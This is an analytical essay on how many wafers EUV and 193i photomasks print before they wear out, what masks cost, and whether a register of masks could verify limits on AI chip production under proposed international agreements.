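A fab that schedules checks by wafer count has to track that count for each mask. For EUV masks, it may also record every load into the scanner and the time spent in storage. Each direct inspection produces a map of defect positions, usually with images. The review adds a classification for each spot and a decision about the mask. If the mask is cleaned or repaired, there should be a record of the work, any new pellicle and the follow-up inspection. Print checks produce lists of repeating defects, tied to particular wafers and times.

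The scanner's exposure log, the inspection machine's defect maps and the mask shop's cleaning history may be stored in separate systems. Some fabs have used software to convert mask inspection maps into the format of their wafer defect database, which lets engineers chart the number of defects on a mask over time and trace a loss of yield to the layer that caused it. If the fab also keeps its print-check wafers, engineers can check earlier ones to find out when a defect first appeared.

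## How many wafers one mask set prints

Fabs log how many wafers each mask prints but rarely publish the totals. The few public figures suggest that a mask for 193 nm immersion (193i) scanners can print hundreds of thousands of wafers. An EUV mask without a pellicle can probably print between 60,000 and 300,000. Many masks of both kinds print fewer because the chip goes out of production first.

### What 193i masks achieve

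The most direct statement comes from Glen Scheid, operations manager of Micron's mask centre. He said at an October 2024 panel that Micron was pushing mask life to the limits, with "hundreds of thousands of wafers from a 193i mask" (Semiconductor Engineering, *Luminary Panel Sees Progress In EUV Pellicle Adoption As Critical For EUV*, 2024). He gave no average and did not say how often Micron cleans such a mask.

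The haze figures from Tseng and colleagues make his statement plausible. Masks in the memory factory they studied eventually averaged over 170,000 wafers between cleans, so a typical mask would print more than 340,000 with a single clean. The ageing test by Dufaye and colleagues is less encouraging. Printed contact holes had already changed size after a dose that may represent around 70,000 wafers, though a fab can correct some of that change.

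Some cost models assume a far shorter life. Jeong, Kahng and Progler (2011), in *Cost-driven mask strategies considering parametric yield, defectivity, and production volume*, assumed that a fab has to rebuild the whole set every 86,000 exposures. They count each field as one exposure, and a 300 mm wafer takes 86, so the set lasts 1,000 wafers. Their $1.1 million set for a 45 nm process therefore adds about $1,100 to the cost of each wafer. If the set lasted 300,000 wafers, it would add less than $4.

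Other analysts count one pass of a whole wafer as one exposure, so the unit is easy to misread. Reading 86,000 exposures as 86,000 wafers would overstate the assumed life by a factor of 86.

### Estimates and surveys for EUV masks

According to Chen, Scheid estimated in October 2023 that optical masks last about five times as long as EUV masks. At that ratio, if a 193i mask prints 300,000 to 900,000 wafers, an EUV mask would print 60,000 to 180,000. A year later, Scheid described Micron as still ramping up EUV production, so he can hardly have based the ratio on many worn-out production masks, and it was probably a projection.

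The eBeam Initiative, an industry forum on electron-beam technology for making chips and masks, asks for opinions on mask life in its annual survey of "luminaries". The 2024 survey had respondents from 49 companies (eBeam Initiative, 2024), and the 2025 survey had respondents from 51 (eBeam Initiative, 2025). They came from chipmakers, mask shops, research institutes and suppliers of software, equipment and materials. Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key To The Future* (2025) reports the 2025 results on mask life.

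| Survey | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Life of an EUV mask without a pellicle, compared with a 193i mask with one | 45% said less than 40% as long |
| July 2024 | Effect of a pellicle on the life of an EUV mask | 33% said at least three times as long |
| July 2025 | Effect of a pellicle on the life of an EUV mask | 57% said up to three times as long |

The two survey results on pellicles are compatible, because a third of respondents could expect at least a threefold gain while 57% expect a smaller one. Opinion may therefore not have changed between the surveys.

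Aki Fujimura of D2S, which manages the Initiative, reminded the 2024 panel that these are opinions. Many respondents work for suppliers that never use a mask in production. Naoya Hayashi of the Japanese mask maker DNP said his company had no data on how long EUV masks last with or without pellicles. He still expected masks without pellicles to have quite short lives, because every clean changes the CD. Scheid thought the answers varied so much because the respondents' companies were at different stages with EUV.

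The survey is also not independent of Scheid. Fujimura said that the 2024 question came from Scheid's talk the year before, and Harry Levinson cited the same talk when he answered it on the panel. By Scheid's ratio, an EUV mask lasts 20% as long as an optical mask, so respondents who remembered his talk would have chosen "less than 40%".

The Initiative planned another survey for 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative At SPIE ALP 2026* (2026), but no figures on mask life from it seem to be public. In Semiconductor Engineering's 2026 round table *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, the interviewer assumed that EUV masks "get used up faster", and none of the panellists, who included Scheid and Levinson, disagreed.

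### Working out mask life from cleans

With so few direct figures, the best alternative is to calculate the life of an EUV mask from its cleaning:

mask life = cleans survived × wafers between cleans

Chen assumes that a mask is cleaned ten times and prints 20,000 wafers between cleans, for a total of 200,000 wafers. At 1,500 wafers a day, each interval takes about two weeks, so the mask would last about 20 weeks in continuous use. Chen concludes that a fab would replace the mask twice a year, though a 20-week life works out to about 2.6 replacements a year.

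The earlier haze formula includes one more interval and would give 220,000 wafers here. But given the losses Micron found after ten cleans, a fab might retire the mask when its tenth clean is due, which would make the total 200,000.

How long a mask lasts depends on how heavily it is used. SemiWiki calculated that the average EUV scanner exceeded 1,000 wafers a day in only a couple of quarters between 2019 and 2022. At 1,000 wafers a day, a mask would print 200,000 wafers in about 29 weeks. If the chip needed only 10,000 wafers a month, the mask would last 20 months.

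Both inputs to the formula are uncertain:

| Cleans survived | 5,000 wafers between cleans | 10,000 wafers | 20,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 15 | 75,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| 30 | 150,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |

The 5,000-wafer column is for a mask that the fab must clean every time it replaces a short-lived pellicle. The other two columns use ASML's target for particles and Micron's assumption. The figure of ten cleans is Micron's result, while 15 and 30 come from older tests on less demanding patterns. The figure of five allows for an unusually sensitive layer.

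The most reasonable estimates for a bare mask seem to be 10 to 15 cleans and 10,000 to 20,000 wafers between cleans, for a total of 100,000 to 300,000 wafers. The range from Scheid's ratio overlaps the lower half of this one.

The interval could be longer than the particle rate suggests, because a particle on the absorber may do no harm. But inspection adds particles, which could shorten it. If the machine adds 0.1 particles per pass, which is its limit, inspecting the mask every 2,000 wafers would double Micron's assumed rate and halve the interval. Scheid also warned that frequent inspections involve a lot of handling, and that cleaning may not remove some contamination. A single particle that stays on could end a mask's life after one clean.

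Chance makes the lives of identical masks differ too. Suppose the fab cleans a mask each time a damaging particle lands, on average every 20,000 wafers, and retires it when the tenth one lands. If particles land at random, the standard deviation of the total is:

20,000 × √10 ≈ 63,000 wafers

About two thirds of the masks would then print between 137,000 and 263,000 wafers.

### How much of the evidence comes from Micron

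The ten-clean result, the rate of one particle per 20,000 wafers and Scheid's two statements all come from Micron. The rough agreement between Chen's calculation and Scheid's ratio is therefore weaker confirmation than if the numbers came from different companies.

Micron's masks may also be unusual. They have no pellicles, so they need more cleaning, and Micron's tight limits on variation may lead it to retire them sooner. But Micron can leave some particles on its masks that the maker of a large processor would have to remove.

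Micron may be more willing than other companies to talk about the cost of EUV. Ezequiel Russell told Semiconductor Engineering that EUV can be hard to justify on cost alone for a company that, like Micron, has its own ways of extending immersion lithography. A company that had committed to EUV earlier might have chosen to publish different figures, though that doesn't make Micron's wrong.

Logic foundries publish little on mask life. TSMC's dry cleaning method might let its masks last much longer than Micron's, but TSMC does not seem to have said how many wafers its masks print. Independent mask makers can't supply the missing figures because they make few EUV masks. Chan-Uk Jeon, who led mask development at Samsung before joining the mask maker Tekscend, told the 2025 eBeam panel that chipmakers' own mask shops produce most EUV masks. Wang (2026) reports in *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing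 despite IP fears, Tekscend says* that chipmakers are sending more conventional masks to outside suppliers but keeping their most advanced EUV masks in-house.

### Why a set has no single life

The masks in a set wear out at different times, and the fab can replace each one separately. Suppose a set has 80 masks, 20 of them for EUV, and each EUV mask lasts 200,000 wafers while each optical mask lasts a million. To print a million wafers, the fab would need five copies of each EUV mask, or 100 in total, and one copy of each of the 60 optical masks. It would use 160 masks without ever replacing the whole set at once.

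The 20 EUV masks would fail at different times. With the random particles described above, the first would typically reach its limit after about 100,000 wafers and the last after more than 300,000. Masks for critical layers would tend to reach their limits earlier because they have less process window to lose.

In Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, Russell therefore describes EUV masks as a recurring cost instead of a one-time investment.

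### What a replacement costs

Levinson told the 2025 eBeam panel that an EUV mask costs around six times as much as an optical one. In *Analyzing EUV Mask Costs* (2017), Lercel of ASML and Kasprowicz of Photronics had expected a ratio of no more than three. They modelled the cost of each manufacturing step and varied seven inputs, such as the price of the blank and the number of masks shipped per week. The ratio was below three in 78% of their scenarios for the year before volume production, and in all of them once volume production had begun.

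In their model, the depreciation of underused EUV equipment becomes the largest part of the cost if a mask shop ships fewer than about five to seven EUV masks a week. Low volume may explain some of the gap between the two ratios. Christopher Progler of Photronics said in 2025 that there were still few EUV masks to share the cost of the specialised inspection machines. Lercel and Kasprowicz also compared EUV masks with advanced immersion masks, while Levinson may have had cheaper optical masks in mind. Jeon said that chipmakers' own mask shops do not set prices as independent ones do, and that nobody knows the price of a mask for the most advanced products.

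Levinson mentioned a price of $10 million to $20 million per set for complex logic chips. If the illustrative 80-mask set costs $20 million and each EUV mask costs six times as much as an optical one, an optical mask costs about $110,000 and an EUV mask about $670,000. The EUV masks make up a quarter of the set and two thirds of its cost. Replacing one EUV mask costs about 3% of the price of a new set, so a fab has no reason to buy a new set when one mask fails.

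The EUV mask's shorter life widens the difference in cost per wafer. A mask that costs six times as much and lasts a fifth as long costs 30 times as much per wafer, if the fab uses both masks until they wear out. In the example, that is about $3.30 per wafer for the EUV mask and 11 cents for the optical one. When one EUV mask replaces four optical masks, the ratio falls to 7.5. At the 2026 round table, Scheid called EUV masks a significant addition to operating costs and said companies consider the price carefully before converting a layer to EUV.

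### Duplicate masks

A fab that prints a layer in high volume needs several copies of the mask at once. Jones (2020), in *Economics in the 3D Era*, puts the average capacity of a new DRAM plant at 75,000 wafers a month, or about 2,500 a day. If such a plant makes a single design and each EUV scanner prints 1,500 wafers a day, every EUV layer occupies two scanners and needs two masks. A third copy lets the fab clean or inspect one while the other two print.

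The fab prints 900,000 wafers a year. At 200,000 wafers per mask, it uses up four or five masks a year for each EUV layer, however many copies share the wafers. With three copies in rotation, the fab buys some of those masks earlier, and if the product ends unexpectedly, it is left with several partly used copies instead of one.

According to Levinson, mask shops are making many more EUV masks partly because masks have short lives, the number of EUV layers is growing, and extra copies are needed during cleaning and qualification.

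### Masks that retire unworn

Most of the public data on how many wafers a set actually prints are over 20 years old. Hutcheson (2000), in *VLSI's Reticle Forecast*, gives typical numbers for logic chips, including ASICs, which are chips designed for one particular use:

| Type of production | Wafers per set |
|---|---|
| Typical ASIC | 10 |
| Large ASIC run | 100 |
| Most common logic run | 1,000 |
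| Average logic run | 3,000 |
| Very high-volume run | 10,000 |

Later sources from the same decade give similar figures. Silicon Semiconductor's *Million-dollar mask sets change the world*, by the market research firm Semico, says that all prototypes and many ASICs need fewer than 100 wafers, while processors and memory chips need a few thousand. Brewer Science, a supplier of lithography materials, took 2,500 wafers per mask as typical for a 90 nm process and 500 for some ASICs.

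The averages for advanced chips are probably much higher now, because masks have become so expensive. Jones estimates that a finished 7 nm wafer costs 18 times as much when the mask set prints 100 wafers as when it prints 100,000. With his mask set price of $10.5 million, this implies a cost of about $6,000 per wafer without the masks. The masks would add $3,500 per wafer over a run of 3,000, but only $105 over a run of 100,000. A company that expects to need only a few thousand wafers therefore has a strong reason to choose an older process.

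Even so, many masks are presumably retired with most of their life unused. An EUV mask that could print 200,000 wafers has used 1.5% of its life after printing 3,000. Levinson described an extreme case at the 2026 round table. The US Air Force has 19 B-2 bombers, so an electronics upgrade might need 19 copies of a chip plus spares. If the chip is small, one wafer could supply them all.

Memory makers also retire masks when they move to a new generation of chips. Jones' roadmap for Samsung has six generations of DRAM between 2016 and 2025, each with its own masks. But a plant that prints 900,000 wafers a year would wear out many EUV masks before the next generation arrived. A foundry that makes small batches for many customers would seldom wear one out, which may be another reason so much of the evidence comes from a memory maker.

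## What a count of registered masks says about a fab's output

Uncertainty about mask life makes it harder to estimate a fab's output from the masks it owns. This could be a problem in arms control for AI, because several research groups have proposed international agreements that would limit AI partly by monitoring the production of the chips it runs on. A register of masks seems convenient for this, since a fab cannot print a chip without its mask set, but it would not show how many chips the fab had made, which an agreement would usually need to limit.

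### Proposals to monitor chip production

Governments would want to count chips at the factory because finished chips are hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, expects satellites and other methods to detect most data centres with the computing power of at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors. Smaller ones look like ordinary commercial buildings. If a government hid its data centres, outsiders could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 processors.

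Production figures also limit how large a hidden data centre could be, but only if the production total is right. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced, and the owners of many of the rest probably can be too. That leaves about a million chips unaccounted for.

The proposal with the most detailed rules on production is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025). MIRI is an American nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to kill everyone if companies build it under present conditions. Under Article VI, an international technical body would track every new AI chip from fabrication until its installation in a declared data centre. Plants the body could not monitor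 would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's executive council could also cap annual production so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw.

Article VI and its commentary do not mention masks, but negotiators could add a mask register because the article covers "key inputs to chip production" and leaves monitoring methods to an annex. The commentary suggests starting with memory and logic chips, the later steps of assembly, and inputs such as EUV scanners.

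Other proposals also concentrate on chips and machines. Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that inspectors could estimate bounds on a plant's output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart of MIRI argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that tracking chips from the factory works better than searching for undeclared data centres, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* of their work does not mention masks.

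Some of the best-known work on verification deals mostly with what happens after production. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, identifies ASML and TSMC as choke points in the supply of chips, but mainly covers how to verify what data centres compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six layers of verification, none of which is a count of masks or wafers: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

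*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives two examples of what inspectors at a fab might verify: that it makes no more than a set number of chips, or that it makes only authorised designs. A mask register suits the check on designs. To check the number of chips, an inspector would have to estimate it from the number of masks, and that estimate depends on how long each mask lasts.

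### How many chips one mask set can print

A common approximation for the number of complete dies (individual chips) on a wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the die's area. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second subtracts the dies that the round edge cuts off.

Nvidia's H100 has a die of 814 mm². A 300 mm wafer has the area of 86.8 such dies, and subtracting 23.4 for those lost at the edge leaves about 63 complete dies. The scanner makes about 80 exposures per wafer, but those at the rim produce incomplete chips. If, for illustration, 60% of the complete dies work, each wafer gives about 38 good ones.

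| Wafers printed with one set | Good dies |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.76 million |
| 200,000 | 7.6 million |
| 500,000 | 19 million |

The wafer total in the first row is roughly what an EUV mask prints between cleans, on Micron's assumption, and the second is Chen's estimate of what it prints in its lifetime. A fab would probably have to replace some of the EUV masks to reach the third total, but the 193 nm masks might last throughout. Raising the yield from 60% to 90% would multiply each result by 1.5, whereas going from the lowest wafer total in the table to the highest multiplies the result by 25.

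These numbers are large compared with the quantities an agreement would have to control. A mask set that prints 200,000 wafers yields more than a third as many dies as the 20.2 million chips in *How to Catch a GPU*. The draft treaty would require governments to declare and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and one wafer holds enough good dies for two clusters of that size. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that outsiders could reliably detect, needs the dies from roughly 265 wafers. A scanner that processes 1,500 wafers a day can print one layer on 265 wafers in a little over four hours.

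An annual cap has the same problem. Suppose an agreement allowed a country to make one million H100-sized dies a year. A fab would need about 26,500 wafers to make them, and could print those in 18 days with a single mask set. If the fab went on to print 200,000 wafers, it would exceed the cap more than sevenfold, and the register might still list only one set.

### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

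The Washington think tank CSIS writes in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. CSIS gives neither the die size nor the manufacturing process, so any wafer count depends on an assumed die size. For comparison, the table assumes exactly 2 million chips and gives wafer counts for three die sizes.

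| Assumed die size | Dies per wafer | Wafers if every die works | Wafers at 60% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 mm² | 125 | 16,000 | 27,000 |
| 670 mm² | 80 | 25,000 | 42,000 |
| 814 mm² | 63 | 32,000 | 53,000 |

If the 2 million include dies that failed testing, the full-yield column applies. At 80 dies per wafer, the whole supply would have taken 25,000 wafers, or 17 days of printing at 1,500 wafers a day.

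Every figure in the table is below the 100,000 to 300,000 wafers that seem reasonable for a bare EUV mask, and further below what Micron reports for 193 nm immersion masks. The missing information about the process therefore hardly affects the conclusion that one mask set could have printed all of these dies and still had most of its life left, assuming they shared a design. An inspector who only counted masks would have seen the same single set if the front companies had ordered 20,000 dies.

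The register might also have helped by providing a check on the customer's identity. If TSMC had been required to record the design and its real owner before making the masks, someone might have asked why an obscure customer needed such a large AI chip. This check would have worked equally well regardless of how many wafers were made.

CSIS also cites an estimate that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets. No measure of a fab's output would reveal this diversion by itself, because it happens after the chips leave the factory.

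### Two ceilings from a mask count

A mask count does set some limits on output. The first is on the total:

total wafers ≤ copies of the mask × maximum mask life

The second is on speed, because a mask can be in only one scanner at a time:

wafers per day ≤ copies of the mask × wafers one scanner prints per day

A finished wafer needs every layer, so the layer with the lowest result, usually an EUV layer, sets the limit for the whole chip.

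At a typical pace of 1,500 wafers a day, one copy of each mask allows about 45,000 wafers a month. An upper limit has to allow for the fastest possible pace. A scanner that printed 160 wafers an hour without stopping would reach 3,840 a day, or about 115,000 a month. If inspectors used the typical figure as a limit, they might accuse an honest fab that was running faster than usual.

The table compares both ceilings with a fab capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, which silentvalue assumes for Samsung's plant in Taylor. The table uses 300,000 wafers as the maximum mask life.

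| Copies of each mask | Monthly ceiling, typical pace | Monthly ceiling, fastest pace | Ceiling on the total | Time for the fab to reach the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45,000 | 115,000 | 300,000 | 6 months |
| 2 | 90,000 | 230,000 | 600,000 | 12 months |
| 3 | 135,000 | 346,000 | 900,000 | 18 months |

The monthly ceiling is lower than the fab's own capacity only with a single copy at the typical pace, and then by just 10%. It would be further below the capacity of the 75,000-wafer memory plant in Jones' figures, but such a plant needs at least two copies for its ordinary work. A foundry with ten designs and one mask set for each would have a combined ceiling of 450,000 wafers a month at the typical pace, nine times the capacity of the 50,000-wafer plant.

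The ceiling on the total is more useful over long periods. A fab that could print 600,000 wafers a year and devoted all its capacity to one design would, with one copy of each mask, have to stop after six months, at 300,000 wafers. If the design took up a tenth of the capacity, reaching that limit would take five years, and by then the fab might well have moved on to a newer chip.

A mask's maximum life also depends partly on what yield its user will accept, because a government determined to break an agreement could keep using worn masks despite poor yields. If wear cut the yield from 60% to 30%, each wafer would still give about 19 good dies of the H100's size. Inspectors would have to set a maximum without knowing how low a yield a fab would accept. If they set it at 100,000 wafers per mask, they would wrongly suspect fabs whose masks last longer, but if they set it at 600,000, the top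 of the earlier estimates, it would seldom limit a fab's output.

Both ceilings assume that the register is complete. A mask fits in a briefcase, so it is easier to hide than an EUV scanner, which is about the size of a bus. To exceed the ceiling on the total, a fab would need secret copies of only the masks that wear out first, which in the illustrative set of 80 are the 20 EUV masks. Chipmakers make most EUV masks in their own mask shops, so inspectors would have to monitor those shops too.

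### Why duplicates look like extra capacity

Duplicate masks raise both ceilings, even if some are only spares. The memory plant that prints 2,500 wafers a day has three copies of each EUV mask for two scanners. A calculation from all three copies gives 4,500 wafers a day at the typical pace, 80% more than the plant prints. The third copy cannot increase daily output unless a third scanner is free.

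An inspector should leave a spare mask out of the ceiling on how fast the fab can print wafers if the fab has no scanner for it. The fab's description of a mask as a spare is not enough, because a register doesn't show whether the mask is running in another scanner, and a mask being cleaned this week may print next week. The inspector should still count the spare in the ceiling on total wafers, because its unused life adds to the number the fab could eventually print.

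Fabs that print without pellicles may also need more spare masks, so a mask count would make them look more productive than fabs that use pellicles, even if both printed the same number of wafers. To correct for such differences, inspectors would need to know where each mask was and how much it had printed, and they could then add up the output directly.

### High-NA, larger masks and masks per layer

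The number of masks needed for a given output also changes with the technology. Aki Fujimura told Semiconductor Engineering that some designs needed more than 100 masks before EUV, and that chipmakers without EUV would have to consider splitting layers over three or four masks to reach 7 nm or below. A fab without EUV may therefore own more masks than one with it and still make fewer chips. Mask life differs too, so neither mask counts nor mask lifetimes from one kind of fab can be applied to the other.

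High-NA scanners, ASML's newest EUV machines, complicate the count again. Their optics shrink the pattern by a factor of four in one direction and eight in the other, so the largest field is 26 by 16.5 mm, half the usual area. The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks* reports that these machines therefore cannot print the largest AI chips now in production, but that limit applies only to a single exposure. A fab can print the two halves from separate masks and join them on the wafer, a technique called stitching.

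An H100-sized die would need two masks for every layer printed with High-NA EUV. If a design with 80 masks moved five of its single-exposure EUV layers to High-NA, the set would grow to 85 masks, but the fab could not make any more chips. High-NA can also reduce the count when one finer exposure replaces two or more on an older machine. An inspector could not tell from the total which change had occurred.

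Stitching also affects the ceiling on speed. The two masks print different halves of the same die, so an inspector who mistook them for duplicates would estimate a ceiling for that layer twice as high as it should be.

Chips that fit in a High-NA scanner's half field need only one mask per layer, but the scanner must make about twice as many exposures to cover the wafer. To the extent that exposure causes the wear, each wafer uses up more of the mask's life. A mask life measured in wafers on an older EUV scanner may therefore overestimate how many wafers the mask will last on a High-NA scanner printing small chips.

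These changes have already begun. In a joint statement with Intel, ASML (2026) reported that Intel uses High-NA in volume production for selected layers of some Panther Lake processors. Intel's High-NA machines had processed over a million wafers, including those for testing and research. Designers can arrange a chip to fit within the half field or use Intel's stitching. TSMC plans to start high-volume High-NA production in 2030, first with six-inch masks, according to ASML (2026).

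The planned 12-inch masks would remove the need to stitch, so a large die would again need only one mask per High-NA layer. Intel and ASML describe the format as 6 by 12 inches, twice as long as current masks but no wider. If TSMC and ASML keep to their schedule of production by 2033, the mask count for the same large chip could rise and fall again within a decade of a treaty signed now, with no change in output. A register would at least have to record each mask's format, its layer and any mask it is stitched with.

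### What a mask register shows

A register is much better at showing which designs a fab can print. The masks have to exist before the first product wafer, so inspectors would have some warning of a new chip. The draft treaty's commentary points out that current AI chips look different from other advanced chips, for example in their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Inspectors with access to the design data could look for such features before production starts. Chip designers would probably object, because the data contain their trade secrets.

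A count of registered masks is most informative when it is zero. The commentary on Article VI considers banning new AI chips altogether if monitoring proves impossible, and notes that someone would still have to confirm that fabs were making only other chips. A fab with no masks for an AI chip cannot print that chip, however long masks last. An incomplete set is almost as informative, since the fab cannot finish the chip without the missing layers. Both conclusions require confidence that no secret masks exist.

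Checking masks could also help verify that a chip matches its approved design. An agreement might, for instance, require every AI chip to contain a circuit that reports its location. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to verify that nobody has tampered with chips between design and production, and concludes that no single technique is enough. Wasil and colleagues suggest examining a sample of chips, possibly partway through production, to confirm that they have the required features. Inspectors could in principle check the masks even earlier, but they would also have to make sure that the fab used those masks and not others.

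Replacement orders add a little information about output. If a fab reorders the same EUV mask several times, it has probably printed a lot of wafers, though it might have reordered because it broke a mask, revised the design or wanted another spare. If it orders no replacements, it could have printed anything from no wafers to as many as the first mask can print in its lifetime. Every estimate for Huawei's dies falls within that range.

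Looking at many layers together would reduce the effect of chance. In the earlier example with randomly landing particles, the life of one mask had a standard deviation of about 63,000 wafers. If each of 20 EUV masks had worn out once, the standard deviation of their average life would be:

63,000 ÷ √20 ≈ 14,000 wafers

Averaging over many masks does not reduce the uncertainty they all share. If outsiders don't know whether a fab's masks last 100,000 or 300,000 wafers on average, a complete round of replacements could correspond to either 3.8 million or 11.3 million good H100-sized dies.

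Counting pellicles would give a finer measure of output at fabs that use them, because one may last only about 5,000 wafers. But pellicle lifetimes are also uncertain, and a fab could buy them for any of its designs.

### Measures that would bound output

The number of scanners gives a better ceiling than the number of masks. For chips with a known number of EUV exposures per wafer:

wafers per day ≤ EUV scanners × wafers one scanner prints per day ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

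At the typical pace, a fab with 20 scanners can finish 1,500 wafers a day if each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures. This limit applies to all such designs combined, and buying duplicate masks does not change it. The limit is loose because scanners can run faster than usual, and wafers of memory chips with five EUV layers would finish four times as quickly. It also does not measure how much of the fab's output was AI chips.

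Wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that a fab puts into production, give a tighter bound. If a fab starts 10,000 wafers for an H100-sized chip, it can produce at most 630,000 working dies, assuming perfect yield. This calculation needs no estimate of mask life, but it does need proof that the wafers went to the declared design. The scanner's exposure records can provide that proof by showing which mask printed which wafer and when. Combined with a mask register, which lists the designs the fab could print, these records give the number of wafers printed with each design.

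The records also provide many ways to catch a false declaration. With 80 masks in the set, each finished wafer should appear in at least 80 exposure records. To hide 1,000 wafers, a fab would have to delete or alter about 80,000 entries and make its blank-wafer purchases and finished-wafer counts match the altered records. Some discrepancies would be innocent, because fabs scrap wafers and sometimes strip the resist and expose a layer again.

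A fab could still falsify all its own records, so inspectors would want measurements that it doesn't control. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker sketches a hypothetical system for the most advanced fabs. It combines reports on chips and chipmaking machines with instruments on the production line, continuous monitoring of everything that passes through the gates, and inspections for tampering and diversion. One possible instrument is a sealed pulse counter on the scanner's light source. Each EUV layer uses about 400,000 pulses per wafer (about 5,000 for each of 80 fields), and a large undeclared run would show up in the total.

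The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for monitoring at factory gates by allowing inspectors to weigh vehicles leaving certain factories and, in some cases, to X-ray them. According to the draft treaty's commentary, chips are harder to monitor because their function is not obvious from the outside. Inspectors at a fab's gate could count wafers leaving for packaging but would need the mask and exposure records to know what was on them.

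The draft treaty would also monitor the fabrication of high-bandwidth memory, which the leading AI chips need, and the later stages of testing, packaging and assembly. These later stages offer another check on the fab's declaration. If the packaging plants receive more good dies than the declared wafers could have produced, the fab's declaration is missing some wafers.

These records would expose how much each customer orders and how well the fab's process works, which chipmakers guard closely. Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral verification authorities and ways to share data while protecting privacy. Such an authority could compare the fab's records in confidence and tell the treaty's members only whether the number of wafers for each design was within the agreed limit.
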